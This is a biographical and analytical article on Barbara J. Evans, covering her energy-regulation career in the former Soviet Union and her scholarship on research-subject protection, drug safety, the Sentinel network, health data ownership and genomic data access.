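# Barbara J. Evans: engineer, lawyer and scholar of health data and medical AI

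## Training and practice before Houston, 1979–2007

Barbara J. Evans is an American professor of law and of engineering at the University of Florida. She writes on health data, genetic testing and the regulation of medical software, including software that uses AI. She took up health law late, after training as an electrical engineer and a mineral economist and spending about ten years on energy regulation in the former Soviet Union. This background suits her subject because medical AI is an engineered product that runs on patients' data, and much of the law about it concerns who may use those data and who is responsible when the product causes harm. Most of the public information about her career comes from her own CV and university pages, so the dates and job descriptions are largely her own.

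### Engineering and mineral economics

Evans earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, with honors, from the University of Texas at Austin in 1979. At Stanford she earned a master's in applied earth sciences (1982) and a doctorate in earth sciences (1984). She specialized in applied hydrogeology, the study of water below ground, and wrote her master's thesis on statistical techniques for managing underground reservoirs. Engineers can measure such a reservoir only at a limited number of wells, so they must estimate what lies between them and how far off the estimate might be.

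For her doctoral dissertation, Evans moved from rock to economics and studied how American copper mines should use their capacity during recessions. A mine is expensive to own even when it produces nothing, so when the copper price falls, the owner has to decide whether to run at a loss, cut back or close. The cheapest choice this year may be the wrong one if demand returns the next. Twenty years later, her work on drugs again dealt with what a company does when a product stops paying for itself.

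Before law school, Evans worked as an engineer and economist in the energy industry. In her CV she lists no employers or dates for this work but offers details on request. She received her law degree in 1994, and a law degree normally takes three years, so about seven years passed between her doctorate and the start of law school.

### Kiev, Washington and Moscow

Evans was already working on post-Soviet energy while she studied law at Yale. She spent the summer of 1992 in Kiev as an economist on a Harvard project for economic reform in Ukraine. From that autumn until August 1994 she was a part-time regulatory consultant to the World Bank, with work in Ukraine, Lithuania and Moldova. She also did one short project for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. She spent the summer of 1993 at the law firm LeBoeuf, Lamb, Greene & MacRae, in New York and Moscow.

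After graduating, she worked on the World Bank's staff as a senior energy economist from September 1994 to March 1996. She managed or served as economist on lending projects in former Soviet countries. Some of the loans paid for modern energy infrastructure and others for dealing with environmental problems left by the Chernobyl accident.

In May 1996 she returned to LeBoeuf as an associate, and two years later the firm made her a partner. She was a partner in Moscow, according to Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *Barbara Evans joins the Health Law Faculty* (2006). She advised American, British and Russian companies on acquisitions and regulatory compliance, and governments on rewriting energy law ahead of privatisation. Her largest project for a government was in Russia, where she supervised the legal team on a World Bank-funded project to support electricity sector reform.

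### The Russian electricity reform

The reform concerned RAO Unified Energy Systems (UES), the national utility. *Russia Edges Closer to Restructuring UES* (Brank and Gloushkov, 2001), written for project lenders, reported that UES produced over 72% of Russia's electricity, owned the high-voltage grid and the dispatch centres, and held stakes of between 14% and 100% in 73 regional power companies. In 1998 customers paid as little as a fifth of their bills in cash and settled much of the rest by barter. Hardly anyone had invested in new plant in ten years, and UES's managers thought they needed $35 billion over the next nine. The World Bank was paying for legal advice, and according to the trade publication World-Gen, restructuring the power sector was also a key element of one of its loans to Russia.

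The usual design for the new electricity industry, which Russia adopted, keeps the wires as a regulated monopoly, because a second national grid would be wasteful, and lets power stations compete. Economists can outline this design on a single page, but a regulatory lawyer has to turn it into rules that will hold when someone with money at stake challenges them. An earlier American–Russian project on the same sector, which USAID ran with the Russian fuel ministry and UES, divided the work in this way. One working group designed the structure and pricing, and a separate legal group designed the regulation to support it.

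A Russian law of May 1998 capped foreign holdings in UES at 25% and reserved 51% of the shares for the federal state. If the reform is meant to bring in outside capital, a lawyer doing that work must find out early whether such limits also apply to the new companies that take over the power stations, and draft an amendment if they do.

An independent power station can't compete unless the owner of the grid must carry its electricity on the same terms as everyone else's. Russia nominally had a wholesale market, but Brank and Gloushkov report that sellers had to sell to buyers chosen by UES, most of them its own affiliates. Competition therefore also required a legal right of access to the grid and, later, a ban on owning both wires and generators.

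Tariffs were an equally difficult problem. The Federal Energy Commission set them, and in principle they had to cover producers' costs and provide a return. In practice, state policy strongly influenced them, and the Commission did not disclose its reasoning. Investors in a plant that will run for thirty years want to know who sets the price, by what formula, and where they can appeal. The government's consultants therefore included in their plan a new federal regulator with the power to license companies.

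The reform also needed the support of existing shareholders. When the head of UES, Anatoly Chubais, proposed a first version in late 2000, minority shareholders objected that it would strip the company of its best assets. The consultants responded by proposing a share swap, in which every UES shareholder would receive stock in each successor company in proportion to their holding. Such provisions are routine in corporate drafting, but without this one, lawsuits could have delayed the reform for years.

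Evans says she was also regulatory adviser to the "Kres Commission", which President Putin appointed in 2000. This was presumably the State Council working group under Victor Kress, the governor of Tomsk, which sent Putin its own proposal in April 2001. Differences between the group's ideas and the economics ministry's plan were one reason the cabinet sent that plan back for revision in May. Evans says she worked as a subcontractor to Andersen Consulting, whereas Brank and Gloushkov name Arthur Andersen as the government's consultant. The two sister firms had only just separated, and the contracts may have been different. In June, with the revised plan due within days, she published an article on investing in Russian power in a *Financial Times* special report.

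The government approved its guidelines later in 2001, as Decree No. 526. CMS's *The new legislation on electricity in Russia* dates the main electricity act to March 2003, a year after Evans had left the firm. The rest of the reform took until 1 July 2008, when UES ceased to exist. Sidorenko, in *Electricity in Russia*, judges the reform close to the textbook version, with the grid still under state control, power stations sold to foreign companies, and the cap on foreign ownership removed, but also records that most regions still had companies exempt from the rule separating wires from generation. It is impossible to say how much of this goes back to Evans's advice, because several sets of consultants were at work and the politicians chose among them.

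### From energy to health law

Evans gave up her partnership in July 2001 and stayed on as counsel until February 2002. She then studied health law at the University of Houston, completing a master of laws (LL.M.) in 2003. The field was new to her, but she wrote her thesis on a familiar kind of problem, gaps in the coverage of a regulation. She revised it for publication in 2004 as *Inconsistent Regulatory Protection Under the U.S. Common Rule*.

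The Common Rule is the federal regulation that protects people who take part in research that US agencies fund or conduct. It requires a review board to examine a study beforehand, participants to give informed consent, and the institution to formally promise to comply (Williams 2005, *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*). It is called "common" because a number of federal departments each adopted the same text as their own regulation (Beskow 2015, *Informed Consent*).

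The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, including some medical software, did not sign up to the Common Rule. It has its own, largely similar rules for studies that support an application to it. Protection therefore depends on who pays for a study and what it is for, so two people could undergo the same procedure in two studies and have different rights. A privately funded study that supports no FDA application can fall outside both sets of rules, unless the institution voluntarily applies the Common Rule to all its research, as some do.

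From September 2003 to June 2004 Evans held a postdoctoral fellowship in clinical ethics at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Clinical ethicists help staff and patients with hard decisions about care. Her talks there covered what patients want to know near the end of life and the "therapeutic misconception", a trial participant's mistaken belief that research is treatment. Early in 2004 she began speaking about genetic testing for cancer, and she then went to Indiana to work on genetics.

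### Indiana and drug safety

In September 2004 Evans became director of the Program in Pharmacogenomics, Ethics, and Public Policy at Indiana University's Center for Bioethics, in Indianapolis. Pharmacogenomics is the use of genetic tests to predict how a patient will respond to a drug. For example, people carry different versions of the genes for the enzymes that break drugs down, so a dose that helps one patient may do nothing for a second and poison a third. In 2004 most of this was still early research. The programme dealt with the law and ethics of bringing pharmacogenomics into clinics. Evans's first paper from Indiana, written with the pharmacologist David Flockhart and the bioethicist Eric Meslin and published in *Nature Medicine*, was about incentives for companies to do the genetic research.

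Research of this kind needs stored tissue and the medical records that go with it, and different rules cover the two. In 2006, Evans and Meslin wrote about reconciling the FDA's consent requirements for stored specimens with those of the Common Rule. The main federal regulation for the records is the HIPAA Privacy Rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It governs how health providers and insurers use and disclose patients' health information, and it lets patients obtain their own records. Evans joined a legal working group on health information privacy for Indiana in 2006, and in early 2007 she spoke to cancer specialists at a HIPAA workshop about access to tissue and data.

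The directorship was half-time. While holding it, she practised law part-time, first in the medical technology group of the Indianapolis firm Baker & Daniels and then, when the group moved in 2006, at Epstein, Becker & Green in Washington. She also taught administrative law and a course on law and genetics at the university's law school.

The influence of her years in energy is easiest to see in a paper on drug safety. *The Unfinished Business of U.S. Drug Safety Regulation* (Evans and Flockhart, 2006) starts from a meeting in February 2005, when an FDA panel had to decide what to do about three Cox-2 painkillers found to carry heart risks. Withdrawing the drugs would hurt patients who depended on them, while keeping them on sale would harm susceptible patients. The panel voted to keep them on sale, but Evans and Flockhart were troubled that FDA could do little except allow or stop sales.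 They compare two ways of preventing fires. A regulator can decide whether shops may sell matches, or the shops can sell them while the state pays for fire brigades and research on flame retardants. They argue that American drug law relied far too heavily on the first approach.

Part of the trouble was that nobody enforced the warnings. FDA approves drug labels but does not police doctors. Congress left that task to the states in 1938, and the states mostly left it to lawsuits. The makers of the allergy drugs terfenadine and astemizole had to withdraw them because doctors kept prescribing them with other medicines that the labels warned against. Lawsuits did little to stop this. In many states a manufacturer that prints a warning shifts the liability to the doctor, and courts judge the doctor by what other doctors do, so if all doctors ignore a warning, there may be no one to hold liable.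 Evans and Flockhart cite studies of medical injuries in general, in which fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim and only 17% of about 3,500 claims involved a negligent injury.

The other part was money, and the paper's treatment of it reads like the work of someone who has regulated a power company. A utility needs its regulator's permission to stop serving customers, even when safety has become expensive, and in return the regulator sets prices that let it recover its costs. A drug company has no such duty. If FDA orders a costly safety programme, the company can drop the drug, and patients lose it just as they would if FDA banned it. Evans and Flockhart want insurers, hospitals and others that gain from safer drugs to share the bill, although FDA had no power to make them do so. They do not want to impose a utility's duty to serve on drug companies, since nobody guarantees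 those companies their costs.

They propose replacing lawsuits over drug injuries with insurance. At least manufacturers and doctors would pay premiums into a scheme that compensates injured patients, and in exchange patients could no longer bring ordinary suits against them. Sweden had run a pool for drug injuries since 1978 and Finland since 1984, and the United States already compensated some vaccine injuries from a tax of 75 cents a dose. Unlike that flat tax, the premiums would depend on each party's record. A doctor who departed from the label but got good results would not necessarily pay more, just as a driver who speeds but never crashes may keep a low premium.

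Evans and Flockhart's account of the problem is more convincing than their proposed solution. To set a fair premium, an insurer must know which drug and whose prescribing caused each injury, and must adjust for doctors whose patients were sicker to begin with. Yet Evans and Flockhart themselves cite an estimate that FDA learns of only 1% to 10% of all adverse events. Patients would have more reason to report an injury to a fund that pays them, but the scheme would still need good clinical data from its first day, and the premiums were supposed to pay for such data, among other things.

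Both authors disclosed consulting work, Evans for Baker & Daniels and Flockhart for two Roche companies. Drug makers might well welcome the plan's end to ordinary lawsuits, though the makers of riskier drugs would pay more under it. Congress did not take up the insurance idea, but in 2007 it gave FDA the power to order safety studies after approval, which addressed one of the gaps the paper had described. Evans had joined the University of Houston law faculty that January.

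## University posts, public service and honors since 2007

### Houston, 2007–2020

Evans returned to the University of Houston Law Center to teach in January 2007, four years after earning her health law degree there. The dean announced her appointment in *A Note from UH Law Center Dean Ray Nimmer* and said she would also help him lead a new initiative on biotechnology and the law. He hoped the initiative would make Houston a world centre for the subject, but conceded that this would take time and money.

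Evans worked in two health law bodies at the school. She co-directed the older one, the Health Law & Policy Institute, until 2013. Local health lawyers had helped the institute develop. It combines policy research with the school's health law teaching, including the master's degree that Evans had earned. The University of Houston Law Center's *Faculty in Health Law* lists more than a dozen adjuncts who now teach there, most of them lawyers at firms, hospitals and companies.

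The other body, the Center for Biotechnology & Law, probably came out of Nimmer's initiative. Evans directed it from 2007 until she left Houston in 2020. Her CV does not describe its activities, so the best guide to them is the research she brought to the university in those years. Much of this was subcontracted by medical teams elsewhere, who paid her to work on the legal side of their studies. The longest subcontract, from 2011 to 2017, was with a University of Washington project that sequenced the genes of cancer patients. Researchers on such a project sometimes find something a participant would want to know, but the test is experimental and the laboratory may not meet the federal quality standards for results used in care. Evans studied whether the researchers are allowed to tell the participant anyway. She also wrote commissioned papers on gene-editing regulation and on who owns the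 data from wearable health devices.

The University of Houston made her a full professor in 2011. She then held three successive named professorships, the last being the Mary Ann and Lawrence E. Faust Professorship, from 2018.

In 2017 she also became a professor of electrical and computer engineering, her undergraduate field. She taught engineering students a course on the law, regulation and ethics of medical devices. People designing sensors or implants need this knowledge early, because the evidence FDA requires depends on what the device does and what its maker says it is for, and changing either late in development is expensive. Over the same years she advised a neurotechnology research centre, funded by the National Science Foundation and industry, on regulation and ethics.

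### The Sentinel System

The 2007 statute that let the FDA order safety studies also required the agency to look for side effects itself, using existing health records, and to cover 100 million people by 2012. The FDA created the Sentinel System in response.

FDA left the records with the insurers and health systems that already held them, rather than copying them into one national database. Each organisation converts its data to a common format and keeps them behind its own firewall. If FDA wants to know whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an old one, a coordinating centre at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute in Boston writes a single program and sends it to all the participants. They run it on their own records, which normally stay where they are, and return totals for the centre to combine.

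Evans joined the privacy panel in 2010, when Sentinel was still a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and stayed until 2019. The panel advised on whether the project needed patients' permission, an issue that could have stopped it. If the work counted as research, the Common Rule would require ethics review and either consent or a formal waiver of it. If it counted as public health work, like tracing an outbreak, the HIPAA Privacy Rule would let insurers release data for it without asking anyone. Early in 2010, federal officials had taken the view that it was public health work. Evans and two other privacy lawyers, Deven McGraw and Kristen Rosati, defended that view in *A Policy Framework for Public Health Uses of Electronic Health Data* (2012).

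The view is legally sound, but a statistician comparing two drugs does the same calculations for FDA as for a journal article, and the difference is who asked for them and why. In her Houston thesis, Evans had objected to rules that protect people differently depending on who pays for a study, and the project she was now advising depended on a very similar distinction.

Investigators also can't settle every safety question with totals alone. An insurer's billing code for a heart attack may be wrong, so they sometimes have to read the patient's chart, after someone has removed the name and other direct identifiers. The public health argument doesn't cover experiments that use the network, because randomly assigning patients to different treatments is research by any definition, and the consent rules apply. Evans lists two subcontracts in this area, one on randomisation in the network (2013–2014)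 and one on privacy and the protection of human subjects (2017–2018).

### Advisory committees

Evans has served on many other federal and National Academies bodies. They mostly write by consensus, so her individual contributions to their conclusions cannot be identified.

The Institute of Medicine committee of 2010–2011 examined the main route to the American market for medical devices that FDA reviews. Under section 510(k) of the device law, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and does not have to prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The older device may have qualified the same way, in a chain that can go back to products sold before Congress began regulating devices in 1976. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the committee pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed many of those first products,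 and it advised FDA to replace the process instead of repairing it. FDA declined almost at once. Most medical AI devices have since come to market through 510(k).

In 2016, a later committee proposed a class of hearing aids that adults could buy over the counter. In 2017, Congress ordered FDA to create one, and shops began selling the hearing aids in 2022.

NASA limits the health risks, such as radiation, that astronauts may run, and a flight to Mars could exceed those limits. In 2013–2014 Evans served on an ethics committee that NASA had asked for advice on this problem. The committee rejected both loosening the standards generally and setting weaker ones for long missions. It would accept only exceptions, under strict conditions. NASA would first decide whether any mission beyond the limits could be ethical, then whether a particular mission was, and only then which willing astronauts might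 go. The committee also wanted NASA to provide astronauts with health care for life.

From 2015 to 2017 Evans belonged to the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises the US health secretary on health data. She co-chaired its privacy subcommittee and its working group on de-identification. Once a hospital has de-identified a record, the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer covers it. The hospital can delete eighteen kinds of identifier or have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Regulators drew up these methods around 2000, when outsiders had far less data to match against a de-identified record. In February 2017 the committee sent the secretary recommendations on de-identification, mainly for better guidance and more research on the risk of re-identification.

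Her committee work on AI was for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Between 2020 and 2022, GAO published three reports on AI in health care, covering drug development, patient care and diagnosis. Evans advised on all three and was a lead for the expert panels on the first two. In such reports, GAO gives lawmakers options instead of recommending one course, and in all three it listed better access to high-quality health data as an option. By the time the third report came out, Evans was working on a project to supply such data.

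### Florida and the CHoRUS project

Evans moved to the University of Florida in 2020 as Stephen C. O'Connell Chair in the law college and professor in the engineering college. The university was carrying out a plan to hire 100 new faculty in AI. Her law courses are torts (the law of compensation for injuries), a survey of health law, and biotechnology and medical AI policy. She also teaches engineers a course on medical AI. In autumn 2023 the engineering college named her its Glenn and Deborah Renwick Faculty Fellow in AI and Ethics.

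Her largest project at Florida is part of Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that builds biomedical datasets for AI research. NIH planned to spend $130 million on the programme over four years from 2022. According to the NIH Common Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the data project teams could spend their funding only on data, not on developing AI models.

One of the four datasets, the Patient-Focused Collaborative Hospital Repository Uniting Standards (CHoRUS), consists of intensive care records. Massachusetts General Hospital received the award, which UF Health valued at $23.5 million. Researchers had already built models that detect sepsis or organ failure early, but according to PRISMAp, a Florida research group that takes part in CHoRUS, the existing detailed datasets each came from a single centre. A model trained on one hospital's patients may do worse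 on another's, so CHoRUS set out to collect data on more than 100,000 patients from hospitals across the country.

The hospitals gather clinical records, scans and continuous traces from heart and brain monitors, along with facts about patients' circumstances, such as the distance to the nearest hospital. They convert these to a shared format, de-identify them and send them to a central cloud. Researchers must request access. The plan also provides for a separate test set so that developers can check a finished model on patients who were not in its training data.

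This is nearly the reverse of Sentinel, where researchers can send out a program to answer a drug-safety question and get back a table of totals. People who train AI models usually want each patient's full record, often for purposes nobody foresaw when the hospital collected it. Privacy then depends much more on how well the hospitals de-identify the data and on who can access it. A doctor's note, for instance, can mention a name or a revealing event in any sentence.

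Evans is the legal studies lead in the project's ethics group. In the University of Florida podcast *NIH's new program expands the use of AI in research* (2022), Azra Bihorac, the Florida physician who helps lead CHoRUS, described Evans as co-lead of the ethics module for the whole grant. Evans said in the podcast that the group was starting by closely examining whether the privacy laws and ethics codes in use since the late 1970s were still adequate. State law complicated the job because the hospitals were in different states. The group also looked at European data protection law for ideas. Evans expected that obeying the law would not be enough to win people's trust, so the group planned to ask members of the public what they wanted, and to ask different communities separately because their worries differ.

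Consent is harder here than in the two Bridge2AI projects that recruit volunteers. CHoRUS uses the records of critically ill patients, many of whom were presumably too ill to discuss data sharing. The law does not require a hospital to ask patients before sharing de-identified records, but the project still has much to decide. In *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, Clayton, Evans and colleagues discuss the choices the four projects faced, from which data to collect to whether users may download them. Downloads matter a great deal because a project can monitor what people do on its own servers but has little control over copies stored elsewhere.

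The dataset covered 23,400 admissions at 14 hospitals in November 2024, according to Bridge2AI's *CHORUS Dataset Documentation*. That was less than a quarter of the planned size. By then, NIH had widened the project from critical care to clinical care in general.

Evans gives 31 August 2026 as the end of the grant, while NIH RePORTER's *Bridge2AI* entry lists 30 November, perhaps after an extension; both dates have passed. When Bridge2AI announced its October 2026 meeting, with Bihorac as one of the chairs, it already described making the datasets in the past tense. NIH is continuing the programme in a different form. *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (NIH, 2026) forecasts three to five new centres that would evaluate AI models and work out how to make them trustworthy and reproducible. Applications are due in March 2027 and work should start that August, so it is too early to say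 whether Evans will take part.

### The AI alignment post

Since September 2024 Evans has also held a post at the College of Medicine's Intelligent Clinical Care Center (IC3, formerly the Intelligent Critical Care Center), which Bihorac directs. In her CV Evans calls herself "Associate Director for AI Alignment" in one place and "Director, AI Alignment" in another. The first is more likely to be the formal title, because IC3 (2022) introduced another professor as Associate Director of Imaging, and the centre also has associate directors for research and education.

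Among AI researchers, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Evans does not define the term in her CV. For a lawyer in a hospital centre, it probably means, more broadly, keeping clinical AI in line with patients' interests, medical ethics and the law. IC3's work often calls for this. Its researchers have built a model that predicts kidney injury over the next 24 hours after surgery, and they have worked on using video of patients' movements to prevent falls. The video could spare a patient a broken hip, but it also films people who are ill and half-dressed. A hospital has to decide who sees the video, how long to keep it, and whether patients can refuse.

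Two months after taking the post, Evans joined the committee that drafts AI policy for UF Health, the university's hospital system. She is also a co-investigator on an NIH-funded project, led by Bihorac, that trains biomedical researchers in AI and runs until August 2029.

### Honors

The Greenwall Foundation, which funds work in bioethics, named Evans a Faculty Scholar for 2010–2013. The award gives scholars who are fairly early in their careers time for research. Evans used it to study how networks like Sentinel could make decisions that the public would accept as legitimate about using people's data without their consent. The American Law Institute's *Professor Barbara J. Evans* page gives the end date as 2014, but the foundation lists her in its class of 2013 and, according to her CV, the funding ended in June 2013.

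The American Law Institute elected Evans as a member in January 2016. Its members are judges, practising lawyers and professors, who choose new members for their professional standing. They draft the Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often cite.

She has been a Senior Member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) since 2006, a grade that recognizes long professional experience and significant work in engineering. It is much less selective than an IEEE fellowship, but few law professors hold it. The Order of the Barons, an honor society of law students at Houston, named her Professor of the Year for 2016–2017.

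## Writing on health data and genomic testing

In 2007, Congress told FDA to build the drug-safety network that became the Sentinel System, but did not require patients' consent. Evans examined this in *Congress' New Infrastructural Model of Medical Privacy* (2009). American privacy law usually starts from individual consent. Evans argued that Congress had treated medical records more like earlier legislatures treated land in the path of a railway. Under this model, the owner has real interests, but the public may need access, and lawmakers set the terms.

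If that is right, it matters a great deal who decides whether a use serves the public. For research without consent, the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the Common Rule leave much of this decision to institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics panels that approve studies. Evans thought IRBs were poorly suited to making it because they are private bodies with informal procedures, and their members often work for the hospital that holds the data or the university that wants to use it.

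In the article, Evans draws a broad conclusion from one statute. Congress authorised a network for a few purposes, chiefly drug safety, and its silence about consent does not necessarily mean that it chose a new model of privacy. Two years later Evans argued more narrowly that where Congress has authorised a particular line of research, regulators should treat its vote as the people's consent, and private boards should not second-guess it. But Congress never votes on most research, so most studies would still need some other test.

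### Patients as owners of their data

In *Much Ado About Data Ownership*, Evans (2011) challenged the growing support for assigning legal ownership of health data. Most states have never settled who owns the data in hospital and insurer files. Privacy advocates wanted patients to own their data so that they could block unwanted uses. Professors Mark Hall and Kevin Schulman also wanted patient ownership, but their aim was for patients to license their records, which would create a market for assembling them. Professor Marc Rodwin wanted the government to own anonymised data. In 2010 a Texas House committee's first recommendation was to settle who owns medical records.

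Evans's case against the privacy advocates rests on a distinction from property theory. Under "property-rule" protection, nobody may use a thing without the owner's consent, and a court will stop anyone who tries. Under "liability-rule" protection, others may take the thing at a price set by a court or agency. People who want to own their data usually imagine property-rule protection, but even homeowners often have only liability-rule protection. A state can use its police power, the general power to protect health, safety and welfare, without paying the owner. It can also take property for "public use" by eminent domain if it pays compensation, and since colonial times American governments have lent this power to private builders of mills and railways. Courts read "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private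 development. Evans concludes that a government could take patient-owned data for commercial research, even if only paying patients would get the resulting therapy.

The federal rules already produce a similar mixture because they make exceptions for public health work, de-identified data and studies for which an IRB waives consent as impracticable. Evans compares an IRB's power to waive consent to a railway company's delegated power to take land. In her view, a new property right would recreate the arrangement that already frustrates everybody.

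This argument is convincing against the slogan "patients should own their data", but two of its details are weaker. Evans thinks that patients who want their data left alone would get no compensation, because data that nobody is allowed to use have no market price. Yet when the government takes a house, an owner who would never have sold it still receives its market price. If other patients were licensing their records, a court could use those prices to set a payment, though it would probably be tiny.

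The other weakness is more serious. An owner can ask a court to stop a taking that has no public purpose, but patients whose records an IRB releases have no equivalent remedy because, as Evans herself points out, the waiver provisions do not require any public benefit. Ownership would therefore give patients at least one protection that they lacked. Many states also narrowed their eminent domain laws after *Kelo*, and they could presumably do the same for data.

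Evans would rather add the missing test directly to the regulations, and she traces how it came to be left out. In 1978 a national commission recommended that boards balance the value of a study against the intrusion. The officials who wrote the Common Rule's waiver had other kinds of studies in mind and left the test out. The health department proposed one for the HIPAA Privacy Rule, but many commenters complained that boards would apply it inconsistently. In 2000 the department replaced it with a test that any study must pass even when the participants consent, and in 2002 it dropped that test too.

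She suggests several ways to fix this but doesn't commit to one. A national body could decide which kinds of research qualify. Regulators could be suspicious of researchers who refuse to disclose their plans, and require them to obtain consent. They could also ask whether the people who supply the data share in the benefit, as nineteenth-century courts did when a town made every homeowner lay a kerb. This last test favours very large networks, in which nearly everyone both supplies data and benefits from it.

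Evans also doubts that ownership would make data easier to get. Against Rodwin, she gives the example of Mary Smith, a patient whose doctor prescribes the painkiller Vioxx. Two months later a hospital treats her for a stroke, and later she sees the doctor again about a skinned knee. If the doctor and the hospital each anonymise their records before reporting them, she will appear in the national database as two different people. Analysts could then link Vioxx to the knee but not to the stroke. Evans goes too far in calling it impossible to join records after anonymisation, because hospitals can run names and birth dates through the same secret formula and match the scrambled results. But she is right that someone has to use the identifying details before they are removed.

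Evans cites consent bias in arguing against Hall and Schulman. A typical drug trial needs 600 to 3,000 people, and if some refuse, others can take their place. In a study of records, though, the people who agree to share their data differ medically from those who don't. The results may then be wrong for the population as a whole, and an opt-out system has the same problem.

Evans compares raw health records to iron ore because they need processing before they are useful. Someone who knows a hospital's coding habits has to find the relevant entries, interpret them and convert them to a common format, and few people can do this work. She therefore saw more promise in the HITECH Act of 2009, which let organisations holding data sell such services at a regulated price, an approach that recalls her earlier work as an energy lawyer.

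Later writers have added other objections to ownership. Evans (2018) warned, in slides for the National Academy of Medicine, that state ownership laws would override the federal access rules and leave a patchwork of rules. Contreras (2019) also rejected ownership in *The False Promise of Health Data Ownership*. The privacy scholar Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, points out that people can sign property away, and that companies would readily make them do so. *Beyond data ownership* adds that companies would then have little incentive to prevent harm to them.

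The idea still has able defenders. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) propose a right based on possession, meaning control of at least one copy of the data. Someone who interferes with that possession could be liable. This right is clearer than the one Evans attacked, but it would protect a hospital's copy as well as a patient's.

### Data commons run by their members

In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2017), Evans proposed that patients pool copies of their health records, which they can already obtain under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, in a "consumer-driven data commons", an organisation whose members make the rules. Joining would be voluntary. Members would decide together which researchers may use the data and on what terms, and anyone who disliked the decisions could leave.

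Ordinary consent gives patients very little bargaining power, since they can only accept the researcher's terms or walk away. In a short companion piece, *Citizen-Led Bioethics for the Age of Citizen Science*, Evans (2017) cites surveys in which up to 80% of Americans want their data to advance science, though they do not contribute it. She reads this gap as a mass rejection of rules that experts wrote without asking the public. Some of it surely is, but many people may never have been asked to contribute.

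The best objection to the commons comes from Evans's earlier work. The members would be volunteers, so consent bias would return. A commons would also need the skilled staff that she had called the real bottleneck, and somebody would have to pay them. A group with a rare disease might overcome both problems, because its members are highly motivated and researchers have few other places to go. A commons for the general population looks much harder. Evans also co-wrote a broader paper on the practical side, *Creating a data resource* (Deverka, Majumder and colleagues, 2017).

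A hypothetical study in a June 2011 draft of Evans's ownership article shows how the three arrangements differ. An investigator wants to know whether statins, the common cholesterol drugs, are associated with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. The investigator needs the records of many thousands of patients and can't ask each of them for permission.

Under the existing rules, an investigator can send a query to insurers and hospitals. They look for anyone who has taken a statin or had the disease being studied, and send those records, with identifiers, to a trusted coordinating centre. The centre matches the records that belong to the same person, removes the identifiers and gives the investigator the resulting lists. If she works at a university, an IRB can waive patients' consent for the step that uses identifiers. If FDA wants the answer for drug safety, the work counts as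 public health and needs neither consent nor a waiver.

If patients owned their records, the FDA could still get the data under the police power. A university investigator would have to buy thousands of licences, and would lose the data of everyone who refused or never answered, unless a legislature gave hospitals or universities a power to take data. Those institutions would then need a quick procedure for using that power, which would probably resemble an IRB waiver, perhaps with a few cents of compensation and a chance to object in court.

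With a consumer-run commons, she would make one request to its governing body. The members could refuse to give her any data, or insist that she publish her results or keep the data on their server. If they agreed, she might get unusually complete records, because each member could have collected them from every doctor and pharmacy. The larger problem is that rhabdomyolysis affects only a handful of every 100,000 statin users in a year, so a commons with 20,000 of them might have one case. The existing rules work best for this question, although they also give the patients the least say.

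### Seeing one's own genome

The commons depends on people being able to get their data, and their right to get genetic data is recent and disputed. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genes, and it also led to changes in the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Since 2014, that rule has allowed people to demand copies of their results from laboratories, including some research laboratories.

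Evans defended this right in a 2018 article in the *American Journal of Human Genetics*, and at greater length in *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act at Age 10* (2019). She argues that science benefits when laboratories store and share genomes, but the people whose genomes they hold bear the risk. A thief might steal the data, an insurer might misuse them, or the police might connect the wrong person to a crime. People can't judge these dangers, or protest, if they don't know what the laboratory holds. In a press release about the 2018 article, which InsuranceNewsNet carried, she added that people who know their genes can find others like them, organise and lobby.

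The main objection is about safety, because research laboratories do not always work to clinical standards and a patient might have an operation because of a mistake. The danger is real, since 40% of the variants that patients had found in raw data from consumer tests were false positives when Tandy-Connor and colleagues (2018) rechecked them. Evans replies that regulators can have both safety and civil rights if they "think outside their usual boxes". The obvious compromise is to release the data with a plain warning and repeat the test in a clinical laboratory before anyone acts on the result.

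Jennifer Dreyfus and Mark Sobel objected in the same journal in 2018 to justifying the release of genomic data as a civil right, and Evans published a reply. Calling access a civil right goes further than the statute. In GINA, Congress told the health department to treat genetic information as health information. The right to a copy comes from the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which applies equally to a cholesterol result, and access to that is not usually called a civil right. Evans argues well that access helps people defend their civil rights, but that is a somewhat weaker claim. The difference matters because officials can limit an ordinary consumer right for the sake of safety much more easily than a civil right.

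A similar dispute followed in *Science*. In July 2018 a National Academies committee recommended that more studies return results to participants. It also wanted the health department to limit the right of access so that it covered only results from laboratories with approved quality controls. Evans and Susan Wolf, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected that this would take away a right people already had. Committee members defended the need for common standards, and Wolf and Evans replied that December. The committee had the better case on which results researchers should offer, since an offer suggests that the result is worth having. But Wolf and Evans were right that participants should be able to demand their results, because a laboratory that keeps doubtful data about someone and shares them with other scientists has a poor excuse for withholding them from that person.

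### Genetic results as speech

Evans had made a more radical argument in *The First Amendment Right to Speak About the Human Genome* (2014). The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set federal quality standards for laboratories that test patients. A research laboratory needs a CLIA certificate only if it reports individual results for use in someone's care. An uncertified laboratory may therefore test a participant's breast-cancer gene, but it would break the rules by telling her that it found a dangerous variant. Evans argued that the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech, applies here because the researcher breaks the rules only by speaking.

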